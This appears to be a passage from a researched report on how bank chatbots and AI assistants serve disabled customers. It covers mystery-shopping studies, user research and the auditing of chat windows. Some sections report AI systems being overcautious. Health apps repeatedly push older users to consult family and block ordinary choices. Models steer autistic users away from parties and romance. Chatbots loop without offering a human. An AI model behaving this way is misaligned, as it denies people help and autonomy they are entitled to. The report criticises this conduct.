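| The firm picked up signs of financial difficulty | 73% | 57% |
| The firm addressed signs of vulnerability | 50% | 31% |
| Confident about next steps and available help | 82% | 54% |

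The vulnerability row matters most here, but the report describes it inconsistently. The summary describes the 50% and 31% as cases where the firm *addressed* the signs of vulnerability, while the main text describes the same figures as cases where it *identified* them. An assistant that replies "I'm sorry to hear about your operation" and then repeats its menu has identified the signs but not addressed them. Either way, the figures record what the tester felt. Staff also did poorly, at 50%.

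The Board did not publish the number of conversations used to calculate each percentage. If the two vulnerability figures were based on 50 conversations each, the 19-point gap between them would be borderline statistically significant. Another figure seems to contain a misprint. The report gives 65% as the share of chatbot users who felt that the firm understood their circumstances, but Financial Reporter's *Chatbot services failing to pick up on signs of financial distress* gives 35%, so it is safer to use neither.

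Testers were not randomly assigned to a chatbot or a person. A webchat typically starts with a chatbot, so many of the testers who reached staff were those whose transfer from the chatbot had worked. This may explain some of live chat's advantage.

The testers were also unusually comfortable with technology. Seventy percent rated their confidence 10 out of 10, and nobody rated it below 5. More than half preferred to deal with companies online.

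The study probably shows a best case for the effort disabled customers would need. One tester had to rephrase a question or pick from a list eight times before the chatbot offered to connect them to a person. Another found the chat only through a search engine. Someone who types with a switch, or who listens to every menu through a screen reader, would take much longer to get past the same obstacles.

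The inference is weaker for recognition, because the testers were playing parts and a vulnerable customer in the Board's sense may simply be short of money. Real customers might also state an access need more directly than a tester who only hinted at one, which could make it easier for a chatbot to recognise. In the example closest to disability, a tester mentioned an operation, as Mr P might have done at Barclaycard, and the chatbot did not ask how the operation might affect them.

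Testers' ratings varied with the kind of chatbot. Chatbots that offered only preset choices accounted for 74% of the experiences rated poor, but 45% of those rated very poor. Being able to type freely is little use if the system cannot understand what the customer writes. In one of the report's examples, a customer writes that a payment is due and that they have just lost their job. The chatbot asks for a few key words, and when the customer explains again, it suggests something like "make a payment".

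### A disclosure that led to the right team

*What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a single test that went much better. Stevens works for Money and Mental Health, a UK charity that assesses how well financial firms serve people with mental health problems. Her account, published in August 2026, covers a test of one bank's in-app chat and does not name the bank.

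The tester told the chatbot that they were struggling with their mental health and that it was affecting their spending, and later that they had a mental health problem. Within about a minute the chatbot detected this and passed the conversation to a human adviser, who acknowledged the disclosure, asked some open questions and explained that a specialist team would be best able to help.

Many of the conversations in the ombudsman's files went wrong at this point. The tester said they were not comfortable using the telephone. The adviser transferred the chat to the specialist team instead of offering a call again, so the tester never had to leave the app or repeat their story. The specialist first checked for any immediate risk of financial harm, then went through the account tools that could limit spending and suggested sources of mental health support.

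The chatbot only detected the disclosure and quickly sent the customer to the right place. People did the rest, including the accommodation in the strict sense, which was changing the route when the tester declined a call. Detecting the disclosure may not even have required a language model. Stevens, discussing a similar chat service that the FCA had praised, says the "AI" was probably keyword recognition or rule-based routing of a kind that contact centres have used for over a decade.

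This case can't be taken as typical. The charity had worked with the bank for years, the bank had revised the chat before this test, and Stevens calls the specialist's help some of the best she has seen in the programme. The tester also stated the problem outright. The case does show that a large organisation can keep a customer on chat from first message to specialist, which makes it harder for another bank to argue that such customers have to phone.

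### Human handoff

In both the good case and the bad ones, much depended on the handoff to a human. The handoff has several parts, and a service can get most of them right and still lose the customer.

The assistant has to offer a way to reach a person. Some of the Board's testers got stuck in loops. In a similar example from the Board, a customer chooses "getting in touch", then "something else", then confirms that they want to speak to someone, and receives a phone number. Respondents to the Payments Association's survey also described loops, including one who could not pay a bill because the chatbot misunderstood them and did not transfer them to a person. The better chatbots asked whether the answer had helped, and offered to transfer the customer as soon as they said no. Others included "speak to a live agent" in the opening menu, which would suit customers who already know the chatbot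 can't help.

The person also has to be reachable by a route the customer can use. A phone number doesn't help someone who cannot speak. The Lending Standards Board's *Financial services sector must improve its online support* (2025) found that ten firms' websites relied too heavily on customers phoning for more information. Someone also has to be available to respond. One webchat tester checked back repeatedly for three and a half hours before live chat became available.

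The new adviser also needs to know what the customer has already said. One of the Board's testers praised a transfer in which they did not have to repeat their details or explain the situation again. Customers who find typing slow or painful benefit most from this. Finally, the adviser needs to be able to solve the problem. The Lloyds customer who could not speak on the phone first reached an adviser who could not see his card number. The FCA found that one firm's customers were still being passed between advisers after it had changed its live chat.

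Companies may not be paying much attention to how their AI systems serve vulnerable customers. *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 senior decision-makers at UK financial firms by ArvatoConnect, an outsourcing company. According to TechRound, only 29% build escalation to human support into their AI systems, and only 27% test those systems with scenarios involving vulnerable customers. ArvatoConnect has an interest in firms feeling unprepared, but executives have little reason to understate their own precautions.

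### The Kindlee index

Kindlee, a company that audits chatbots for financial firms, came closest to directly testing whether chatbots accommodate disabled users. According to The Canary's *Bank AI chatbots are failing disabled, immigrant and older users* (2026), Kindlee held 98 controlled conversations with the chatbots of nine institutions, including HSBC, Santander, Aviva and PayPal. It used six invented customer profiles, one of them a wheelchair user, and reported that 82.7% of the conversations with vulnerable users ended in severe or critical failure.

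This is the right kind of test because the customer has a need and the tester looks at what the chatbot does about it. Carla Canino, the founder, described a chatbot that told an elderly customer to log into online banking after she said she had no digital access. Canino also described visually impaired users who failed a verification task that required sight. These failures are easy to recognize, and anyone could try to reproduce them.

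Kindlee (2025), in *The Cost of Trust Edition*, combines its results into an index from 0 to 10, on which a higher number means more risk. The components are accessibility success rates, bias risk, readiness for EU law, how often conversations escalate to staff, and user friction. Kindlee gives no weights or scoring rules, and there seems to be no public method document. It is unclear whether a handoff to staff improves or worsens a bank's score, which is the main thing a customer who needs a person would have to know.

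The published numbers are also not quite consistent. The industry average of 7.7 was labeled "critical" in November 2025 and "severe" by March 2026. Western Union is listed as critical at 8.45, although that category starts at 8.5. The index also changed its name between the two dates, from Cost of Trust to Conversational Trust.

Even with an open method, 98 conversations would be too few to support a ranking, since that is about 11 per institution and fewer than two for each pairing of an institution with a profile. Failure rates for the five vulnerable profiles ranged from 77% to 89%, but with about 16 conversations per profile, the gap between the lowest and highest rates is only about two conversations. Wheelchair users had the highest rate, which is odd because using a wheelchair does not in itself make a chat window harder to use. They may have asked about access to branches and received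 poor answers, but we can't tell without transcripts.

Kindlee published results for five of six profiles. If the sixth was a customer with no particular needs, its failure rate is the most important missing number. A chatbot that fails 80% of disabled customers and 30% of the rest is discriminating, and would need a different remedy from one that fails 80% of all customers.

Kindlee also has a financial interest in the results, because every bank with a bad score is a possible client. Canino's *The $400 Billion Blind Spot* presents Kindlee's product as a way to achieve "fairness compliance" and "revenue recovery". The first version of the study came with an estimate that fixing the problems would return 484% within 18 months, and the second with an estimate of 1,578% over three years. The failures may still be real, so the two examples are worth testing again, but the league table is best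 ignored.

### What test customers can and cannot measure

A test customer can notice when a service leaves out information. The European Banking Authority's *Report on its mystery shopping exercise into personal loans and payment accounts* (2023) found that in over half of online visits to electronic money institutions, a type of payment firm, staff never mentioned that opening an account would require personal information. This was a particular problem in online chat. Real customers could hardly have complained about the omission because they did not know about it.

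The same goes for access needs. All the banks in Which?'s 2025 table said they accept Relay UK. A tester who has read the table will notice when a chatbot fails to mention the relay service, while a customer who has never heard of it will not. The tester can also ask every bank the same question in the same words, and this control makes the method worth using in tests of a model.

Test results depend a lot on who the tester is. A sighted tester will not find out whether a screen reader announces the chatbot's replies, and a tester pretending to be unable to speak can still make a phone call after the test. The tester who rephrased a question eight times was paid to keep trying, but a respondent to the Disability Unit's survey wrote of having an energy-limiting condition and needing to save energy for other things. A study that counts only whether testers eventually got through will overstate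 how many real customers would.

A tester who starts from a bank's public homepage without an account can't get past the identity check, so the test can't show whether the bank would have opened a dispute. The BehindLogin Chatbot Experience Benchmark 2026 avoided that problem by observing verified bank customers as they used chatbots inside their own apps. DIGIT reports that many providers had built conversational interfaces without the operational capability to resolve issues. Because real customers each bring a different problem, finding out whether an access need changed the result still requires making the same request to the same bank twice, once with the need and once without it.

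## What disabled people find when they use AI assistants

Researchers who watch disabled people use an assistant can see where a conversation goes wrong and what the person thinks of it. Few have done this with the chatbots companies provide for their customers.

For *Blind and Low Vision Users' Experience With AI-Infused Banking Chatbots*, Sözer and Karapars (2026) asked five people in Istanbul, four blind and one with low vision, to use the chatbots in three Turkish banks' mobile apps. All five already banked by phone, but four had never tried a banking chatbot. They used screen readers and worked in the researchers' accounts, which held small sums of real money. Each person tried the same four tasks with every chatbot, and the table shows how many of the five succeeded.

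| Task | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the current gold price | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Find the remaining credit card limit | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Review the day's card spending | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pay rent to a saved recipient, with a note | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Half of the 60 attempts failed. Bank C's chatbot did worst, succeeding in 6 of 20 attempts, yet three participants called it very easy to use. Sözer and Karapars put this down to its accessibility. It had few unlabelled buttons and its tables worked well with a screen reader, which pleased people who usually struggle with banking apps. But it could not work out how much credit was left on a card. Participants also rated Bank C above Bank A on a standard usability questionnaire, although they had completed more tasks with Bank A. The researchers distrusted these scores because participants had trouble answering the questions when they heard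 them read aloud. Still, a bank that relied on satisfaction ratings could easily miss that customers who like its chatbot often can't complete their tasks with it.

Participants often blamed themselves, assuming they had chosen the wrong words. In one exchange, they asked about spending on a card that nobody had used. The chatbot correctly replied that it had found no operation for their criteria, but they thought it had failed to understand. Participants gradually switched from ordinary sentences to short, technical-sounding keywords. Customers who blame themselves for a failure are unlikely to complain, which is another reason complaints understate the problem.

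The researchers conclude that written replies suit simple tasks and that menus and buttons suit complicated ones, such as paying rent. Their results don't support this very well, because Bank B's chatbot was the only one anyone paid the rent with, and it relied mostly on written replies. The findings are preliminary, and no sighted customers tried the same tasks, so we can't tell how many of the failures were related to blindness. Some were, such as when the screen reader's cursor landed at the end of a reply and led people back to older messages.

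### Help without asking another person

Most of the other research concerns general assistants such as ChatGPT, which disabled people choose for themselves and often like. The Digital Accessibility Centre's *AI, Accessibility, and Trust* describes Siân, who has cerebral palsy and limited use of her hands. Creating a table in Word takes her around 45 minutes through the menus, but she can get ChatGPT to do it with one spoken instruction. She also kept pressing the wrong number in a company's automated phone menu until ChatGPT told her where each option led.

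Sophie, who has dyslexia, types a letter as she would say it and has ChatGPT make it sound formal. The centre, which tests products for accessibility, chose these users for a blog post. Nobody seems to have timed Siân's table, but even if it took her only ten minutes, the gain would be large.

Part of the benefit of AI assistants is social. In *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026), 19 blind and low-vision people described using AI for small tasks they used to ask relatives and friends to do, such as reading a label. This let them ask people only for help that needed a person.

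Some people also find it easier to tell a machine about a disability. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 American adults with a wide range of disabilities. Six found it freer or less effortful to disclose to an assistant than to people. One, who is blind or has low vision, described telling rideshare drivers about the disability so that they would call out on arrival, and then having them cancel the ride. Three others told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that would store the information.

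### Answers that a blind user cannot check

A blind person who asks an AI what is in a photo often has no way to tell whether the answer is right. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that measured how often such answers were wrong. Twenty blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using an app the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took photos, heard descriptions and asked follow-up questions, producing 551 diary entries. The researchers then checked the app's answers against the photos.

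The first descriptions were very good, and 92% contained nothing invented. The app did worse on the 626 follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer 10.8%. When the question involved reading text or graphics, 34.6% of answers contained at least one invented detail. Some gave the wrong address, cooking time or dose of medicine, such as 100mg instead of 200mg.

Participants nevertheless rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. The low ratings typically came from people who had discovered an error immediately, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One person asked whether there was blue mould on some cheese. The app answered no, but a friend nearby saw some. Without the friend, that answer would probably have earned a good rating. The trust scores mostly reflect the errors that people caught, so a high score from blind customers is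 poor evidence that a chatbot gave them correct information.

The error rate is out of date, since GPT-4o is a 2024 model and current models are much stronger. But checking is still difficult, and rarer errors could be harder to catch if people stop looking for them.

The people Dey and colleagues interviewed coped by checking answers against what they already knew, and one caught a wrong measurement this way. This works least well for unfamiliar subjects, which are often what people ask about. They also tended to take financial, medical and navigation questions to people instead. A blind customer who followed that rule would not rely on a bank's chatbot for almost any banking question. The rule also requires knowing in advance which questions are important, and a question about a card's expiry date may not seem important until the card stops working.

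In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, one participant said blind people are "probably least able to tell" when an AI is inventing things. Another said they had to trust AI if they wanted to work quickly without constantly asking for sighted help.

An answer can also be accurate but useless. According to *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people who asked AI tools for help with their computers received instructions that referred to things on the screen they couldn't see, which could leave them stuck halfway through a task. People on accessibility forums often gave exact keystrokes instead. Assistants can do better when asked. Chris, a blind user the Digital Accessibility Centre spoke to, asked for omelette instructions "from a blindness perspective" and got ones based on touch, sound and smell.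 He would still never trust AI to tell him when to cross a road.

### Help that ignores the person, or won't leave them alone

Seven of the 12 people in the study by Taheri and colleagues described an assistant failing to use information about them that it had or could have had. For five of them, it ignored a physical limit they had stated. One had told an assistant all about their muscular dystrophy while planning a diet, but when they later mentioned feeling unwell, it suggested getting up and taking a walk. Another, who has spinal muscular atrophy and cannot stand, named the condition and asked about a medicine, and the assistant warned them not to stand up too quickly.

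Assistants also overused what people had told them. After one participant mentioned that their caregivers prepare things in the morning, the assistant ended every bedtime reminder to drink water with advice to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. Another recommended the same wheelchair taxi company in every answer about a trip. A third kept warning a participant about their disability benefits, which they already understood and had not asked about.

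The users were mostly annoyed rather than hurt, except for one person with multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder. When this person asked what jobs would suit their access needs, which include feedback that isn't harsh, the assistant told them, in effect, to get better at taking criticism. A writing tool also suggested changing a description of them as an author "with" multiple sclerosis to one "despite having" it. This person had heard the same things from people, and assumed that the AI had learned them from its training data.

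These examples come from general assistants that keep information from earlier chats, and few company chatbots have as much information about their users. But a company chatbot can still fail to account for what a person said three messages ago, and one with access to a customer's record can mention a disability that is irrelevant to the question.

When describing how they mention a disability to an assistant, six of the 12 people interviewed began with an instruction rather than a diagnosis. For example, they asked the assistant to leave out asterisks because of a screen reader, or to suggest places a wheelchair can reach. One of them pointed out that an assistant doesn't ask, so the user has to volunteer whatever matters. Nobody spontaneously proposed that assistants should ask about disability, and one person disliked the idea. To accommodate customers, an assistant therefore has to act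 on a stated need without a medical explanation. It also has to work without a note in the bank's records, since most disabled customers never supply one.

Taheri, who led the interviews, told participants that she is disabled and uses AI assistants daily. She and her colleagues think this made people franker, but acknowledge that it could also have steered their answers. She sometimes offered her own bad experiences as examples.

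### Speed and authorship for people who use communication devices

People who speak through a communication device typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in speech, according to *I, Robot?* (2025). *It's Complicated* (2026) reports rates as low as two words a minute for some users of text-based devices, especially those who also need another way to operate the device. A 40-word explanation of a disputed payment takes about 15 seconds to say, about two and a half minutes to compose on a typical device and 20 minutes at the slowest speed. If a chatbot asks the customer to rephrase it, that time doubles. Two of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed type slowly, and for them an assistant that remembers their needs is a matter of access, even if other users dislike being remembered.

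Slowness also affects how other people see the speaker. *It's Complicated* cites research in which conversation partners formed negative views of people who use these devices. A voice agent may interrupt slow speakers or hang up on them.

AI can speed up composition by predicting what a person is about to say, but the predicted words may not be quite the ones they would have chosen. *I, Robot?* cites earlier work in which device users gave up some control over a comment to deliver it in time. A customer facing a chatbot's time limit might likewise accept "cancel my card" when they meant to cancel one payment. *I, Robot?* is one user's account of trying a system trained on their own past speech, in an attempt to keep the speed while still sounding like themselves. The voice matters too. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), which includes interviews with six device users from multilingual or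 culturally underrepresented backgrounds, found that users come to like a synthetic voice but rarely feel it is fully their own.

It is hard to test whether such a system conveys what a person meant. Researchers often ask people to copy a given text and then count their mistakes, but, as *It's Complicated* notes, people normally use these devices to express their own thoughts. All three works are about the devices and their users, so they are only indirect evidence about how a company's assistant would treat a customer who uses one.

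### When protection becomes a barrier

For *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment. They interviewed 31 directly and relied on doctors and relatives for information about the other 14, most of whom had severe impairment. The participants used health apps and chatbots with safeguards. These tools gave cautious answers, told users to consult family or a doctor, broke tasks into steps or ended long chats.

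Doctors and relatives liked these safeguards, and one doctor praised a system for indicating that it was uncertain. Almost everyone with mild impairment complained about the safeguards. One man could make certain decisions himself, but his system kept prompting him to consult his family. He said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Another participant wanted to change the time of a reminder, and the app required a second person's face for approval. A third said that the accessibility features were the barrier, because they turned tasks she could do alone into many steps that involved other people.

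People with more severe impairment complained less, but Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that the safeguards suited them. These users may have lowered their expectations, or a relative may have been doing the difficult parts. One man with moderate impairment said that the limited information would once have made him angry but was now just right. The findings are about health apps, where a wrong answer can be dangerous. A bank has less reason to be so protective over a routine question, though it does have reason to be careful about fraud. A sensible rule for both is to offer step-by-step help or a relative's involvement, and to let the user decline.

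The study says little about younger adults with learning disabilities, and Sophie's account of writing letters is only one person's experience of dyslexia.

Disclosing autism can also make an assistant more protective. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), Wohn, Çarık and colleagues compared the advice that six models gave with and without a mention of autism. When autism was mentioned, the models were more likely to advise avoiding parties, confrontations, new experiences and romance. The researchers then asked 11 autistic adults what they thought of examples of the advice.

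The participants disagreed about the models' advice. One was furious that a model had advised an autistic person against asking someone out, and said that such advice could do harm. Another thought the advice made sense in that case. A third appreciated the caution because they didn't want to be pushed towards burnout. Some changed their minds. One had assumed that the models' reasoning was condescending, then read it and found that it was about the person's comfort. The advice may have been better than it looked, or a fluent explanation may make bad advice more persuasive.

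Participants agreed more about style. Several liked the answers to autistic users because they were more specific, and found the ordinary answers wordy. The paper's title comes from a participant's reaction to an answer so cold that it seemed written for someone without emotions. Most participants would still tell an assistant that they are autistic when asking for personal advice.

When a customer discloses a disability, the safest approach for an assistant is to change how it explains things without removing options. An autistic customer may well welcome shorter, more literal instructions but may also want to speak to someone on the phone, and the assistant shouldn't assume otherwise.

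### How much small studies can establish

These studies are good for revealing which failures exist. If a problem affects one user in ten, a study with five randomly chosen participants has a 41% chance of including at least one person who encounters it. The chance rises to 72% with 12 participants and 88% with 20. Seeing no failures is much less informative. All five participants found their card limit with Bank B's chatbot, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%.

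A single failure can be strong evidence of a recurring problem if its cause is clear. Bank C's chatbot couldn't do the subtraction, so it would almost certainly fail other blind customers too. The advice to take a walk is weaker evidence, because the same model might have answered sensibly on another day.

Interviews can also show why a failure matters. A log of the chat about jobs would show a polite answer about learning from feedback, but not that the user had come to expect such judgments from ChatGPT and now used it without an account so that it could not learn enough about them to evaluate them.

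Five of 12 people in an interview study can't be taken to mean 42% of disabled users. Taheri and colleagues say that their counts show only how an experience was spread across their sample. Their participants had to be current or former regular users. Dey and colleagues chose people partly for their experience with AI, and everyone in the diary study was an expert user of such apps. People who tried an assistant once and found it impossible to use are mostly missing from these studies. But heavy users have more chances to run into rare failures, so it isn't clear whether these samples make assistants look better or worse than they are.

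The kind of record also affects how well researchers can check an answer. In the diary study, they could compare each answer with the photo. In most of the interviews, they had only the person's memory of the conversation, which may leave out what the person typed just before the bad answer.

### Disabled people as judges

Several studies have asked larger numbers of disabled people to rate text. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared how 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models rated the toxicity of 200 social media comments on a scale from 1 to 10. Of these comments, 175 were ableist, meaning that they demeaned or stereotyped disabled people. Disabled people gave the ableist comments an average rating of 7.07, compared with 6.01 from non-disabled people. The models' averages ranged from 5.32 (Gemini) to 6.91 (Llama),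 and three commercial toxicity filters averaged between 3.3 and 4.0.

The biggest gaps between disabled raters' and models' ableism scores involved remarks that sound kind. Disabled raters gave 8.40 to a comment that praised a blind person's fashion sense "even though you can't see", and Gemini gave it 2.60. Models also overestimated ableism in some comments. Disabled raters gave 1.33 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, and Claude gave it 6.6. A company using these models to check its chatbot's replies could therefore have missed condescension and flagged a customer's legitimate objection to it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge differently.

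Another 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. They found many of the explanations vague, clinical or judgmental, and wanted more warmth and more about what disabled people's lives are like.

Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, got a more favourable result for AI. They compared GPT-4o's notes on ableist passages in short stories with notes based on the work of 110 disabled annotators. More than 100 other disabled people agreed equally with both sets but significantly preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and easier to read, though they valued the emotional depth of the human notes. Smith and colleagues had told their annotators to write in the objective tone of a spell checker and to avoid personal examples, which may partly explain the result. Personal examples were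 much of what Phutane and colleagues' participants had found missing from the AI's explanations.

Disabled people disagree with one another about what is ableist. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), disabled raters in the United States were quicker to recognise ableism in remarks that sounded like concern or advice, while those in India paid more attention to the speaker's intentions. Compared with disabled raters, Western models tended to overestimate the harm, and models made for Indian languages often underestimated it.

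For *DisaBench* (2026), Kim, Tanase and Mallon of Microsoft put 175 prompts to three models and had people with disabilities label the 525 answers as harmful or safe. These raters judged about one in seven answers to non-hostile questions harmful. One model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to find out whether an egg was done.

Two of the four annotators judged each answer, and they disagreed on 27% of them. Kim and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 means raters agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, but kappa was only 0.09 for pity. When they rated the prompts, annotators gave their highest scores to the kinds of harm closest to their own disability. Their experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, but not deafness or speech disabilities, so the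 panel may have missed things a deaf person would notice.

This suggests that people can judge some failures of a customer-facing assistant much more reliably than others. Most raters would agree that an assistant fails a customer who can't speak if it tells them to call. They may well disagree about whether "I'm so sorry to hear that" is kind or patronising, so a company that wants to know should ask several people who share the customer's disability.

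## Accessibility audits of chat windows and of the pages models write

In an accessibility audit, software, experts and sometimes disabled testers check a product against accessibility criteria. Audits deal mostly with questions that have clear answers, such as whether an assistant's send button has a label, rather than questions people may argue over, such as whether its sympathy is patronising.

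The criteria usually come from WCAG, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. Each WCAG success criterion is a statement that is either true or false of a given page. The criteria have three levels, A, AA and AAA. Most organisations aim for AA, which includes everything at level A.

### Scope and sample

The standard procedure, W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026), has five steps: define the scope, explore the product, choose a sample, evaluate the sample, and report the findings. Suppose a bank wants an audit of its website, including the chat window where customers can dispute a card payment.

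The auditor and the bank first agree on what the audit covers. Under W3C's method, they cannot leave out awkward parts or content from other companies, so the bank cannot exclude the chat window just because a supplier built it. They then choose a target level, normally AA, and list the browsers and assistive technologies that the site has to work with. For a high-street bank, these might include two screen readers on Windows and the ones built into phones.

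The auditor then explores the site and needs an account to do so properly. W3C adds that the account may need realistic data. For example, an auditor couldn't test the process for disputing a payment if the account had no recent payments.

A chat window is one page with many states. The auditor might list the closed launch button, the open window, a reply with a link, a reply with preset choices, the identity check, an error message, the wait for a member of staff and the survey at the end. The sample should cover every common view, essential function, type of content and technology that the auditor has found. Groves (2026), who contributed to the method, supports this approach in *How many pages is enough in an accessibility audit?* because the sample then represents the meaningful differences within the product. The reasoning is sound, since auditing fifty pages built from one template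 adds little to auditing one.

The auditor also adds a random sample a tenth the size of the chosen one, such as 8 views on top of 80. If the random views contain a new kind of content or a new fault, the chosen sample was not representative and the auditor extends it. Random sampling is hard with a chatbot that uses a language model, because its replies have no web addresses to draw from and the same question can produce a different reply each time. The auditor has to record each prompt and save the reply.

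Finally, the sample must include complete processes. If a customer can open the chat and describe the dispute but cannot operate the identity check, the accessible steps do not help. W3C asks auditors to follow the default path, in which the customer makes no mistakes and chooses no unusual options, and then any branches that are both common and critical to finishing. A transfer to staff would probably qualify. The branch that begins when a customer types that they cannot use the phone might be missing from the sample unless the auditor thinks of it.

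### What automated scans catch

An automated scan loads a page and checks its code against a set of rules. Many scanners use axe-core, an open-source engine from the accessibility company Deque.

W3C's *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* (2026) specifies how to write accessibility test rules so that different tools and people get the same result. Each rule needs an applicability, which defines the parts of the page it tests, and at least one expectation, which those parts must meet. A simple rule for a chat window could apply to every element with the button role and require each one to have a name that assistive technology can read. Each button passes or fails separately. If the page has no buttons, the outcome is "inapplicable". A tester who can't determine the result records "cantTell", which keeps an unfinished check from looking like a pass.

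Every rule must include examples that should pass, fail and be inapplicable, so that tool developers can check their tools against known answers. Rule writers must also state their assumptions. W3C gives the example of emoji, which WCAG does not clearly classify as text or images. If a rule doesn't state which it assumes, two tools could give different results for the same emoji with no explanation.

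The button rule also shows the limits of the approach, because a send button passes even if its name is "button" or "image 14".

Estimates of how much scans catch vary widely because they count different things. *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing* (van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found conventional scanners reliably check perhaps 15 to 30% of WCAG's criteria. Deque's *Accessibility Coverage Report* counts individual problems instead, and reports that axe-core detected 57.38% of the nearly 300,000 problems found in audits of more than 13,000 pages. The Web Almanac, an annual report on the state of the web, cites a comparison by the UK government's GOV.UK team in which every popular tool found less than half of the errors.

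Deque sells testing tools and has an interest in the higher number, but both ways of counting can be right. Scanners are good at detecting low-contrast text, which is very common. If a page has 40 pieces of low-contrast text and a chat window that keyboard users can't leave, a scan could find 40 of the 41 problems, or 98%, and miss the only one that stops those users from doing anything else.

A scan also can't show whether anyone can finish a task. *What Automated Testing Misses* (Logan, 2026) lists six problems that can pass a scan, including a shop where every photo has the description "product image", a payment button that runs off the screen when the customer zooms in, and a pop-up that the customer can't escape. In an audit of a chat window, a scan can quickly catch obvious faults before the slower work begins.

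### Testing by hand

The auditor next tries to complete the dispute using only the keyboard. They press Tab to move forward and Shift+Tab to move back, checking that they can always see where they are, that the order makes sense, that every control works, and that they can close the chat and return to the page. This takes minutes and would expose several of the worst faults in chat windows.

Auditors then repeat the task with a screen reader, preferably without looking at the screen. They check whether they can find the launch button, tell when a reply has arrived, and reread the last message without going through the whole conversation. An expert who uses a screen reader only for testing will miss some difficulties and report others that don't affect people who depend on one every day, since those people know shortcuts that auditors don't.

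W3C strongly recommends involving disabled people who are not professional evaluators, but does not require it. An audit can therefore follow W3C's method in full even if no disabled customer has used the chat window.

### Severity, reporting and retesting

The level of a WCAG criterion is a poor guide to how severe a fault is. The requirement to announce status messages is at level AA, below the level A requirements that organisations usually treat as the minimum, yet a blind customer may be unable to use a chat window that never announces its replies. WCAG has no severity scale, although W3C suggests recording severity to help teams fix problems. The most useful scale for a customer-facing assistant rates each fault by its effect on the task. An unlabelled close button is an annoyance if the Escape key also closes the window, but an unlabelled send button may prevent the customer from completing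 the task.

For each fault, an audit report should give the criterion it breaks, the steps to reproduce it and at least one example. W3C is wary of overall scores because no known metric is reliable, accurate and practical enough, and some can mislead. An auditor who has tested only a sample cannot declare the whole site conformant, since the untested pages may have other faults. That is a good reason to distrust blanket promises of conformance like the ones that led to the order against accessiBe.

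After the bank makes its repairs, the auditor repeats the failed steps and tests a partly new sample. W3C suggests keeping about half of the old sample so the results are comparable, and replacing the rest so the bank doesn't fix only the views it knows the auditor will check. Chat windows need frequent retesting because the supplier can often update them without any change to the bank's site.

### Faults peculiar to chat

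Unlike an ordinary web page, a chat window changes constantly, often while the customer is doing something else, and it usually sits on top of another page. Both cause accessibility faults that auditors rarely find elsewhere.

| Fault | WCAG 2.2 criterion | Can a scan find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The screen reader doesn't announce a reply | 4.1.3 Status Messages (AA) | No |
| Focus jumps away after the customer sends a message | 2.4.3 Focus Order (A) | No |
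| The send button has no name | 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value (A) | Yes |
| A keyboard user can't leave the chat window | 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap (A) | No |
| The chat window covers the control that the customer has reached | 2.4.11 Focus Not Obscured (AA) | No |
| Zooming in cuts off part of the window | 1.4.10 Reflow (AA) | No |
| The chat closes on a customer who types slowly | 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (A) | No |

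Developers can have a screen reader announce replies by marking the conversation as a live region, a part of the page whose changes the screen reader reports wherever the user is. But most chat windows display a reply a few words at a time as the model writes it. If the live region picks up every addition, the screen reader may read fragments, interrupt itself or start the sentence again. Developers who notice this sometimes remove the live region, and then the user hears nothing. It works better to stream the text on screen, announce a short "replying" message, and pass the complete reply to the screen reader once it is finished.

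WCAG covers only part of this problem. Criterion 4.1.3 requires that assistive technology can detect a status message without the user moving to it, so a chat window that makes a screen reader read a reply in twenty fragments arguably passes. Auditors should report the fragmented reading anyway.

Focus is the point on the page where the next key press will take effect. Some chat windows disable the send button as soon as the user presses it, and others remove a set of preset choices after the user picks one. The control that had focus then no longer works or no longer exists, and the browser may send the user back to the top of the page, where they have to tab through the site's menus to return to the chat. This can happen after every message, which is exhausting for someone who presses each key with a switch. The usual remedy is to move focus to the text box.

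A screen reader also has a reading position, separate from focus, and WCAG gives less guidance on where that should go. For the blind customers in Istanbul, the cursor landed at the end of a reply, and they were led back to older messages. WCAG may have no criterion that clearly forbids this.

Send buttons often show only a picture of a paper plane. Unless the code gives the button a name, a screen reader announces just "button", and a chat window may have four such buttons in a row, for attaching a file, sending, minimising and closing. People who control a computer by voice also have trouble, because they have no name to speak.

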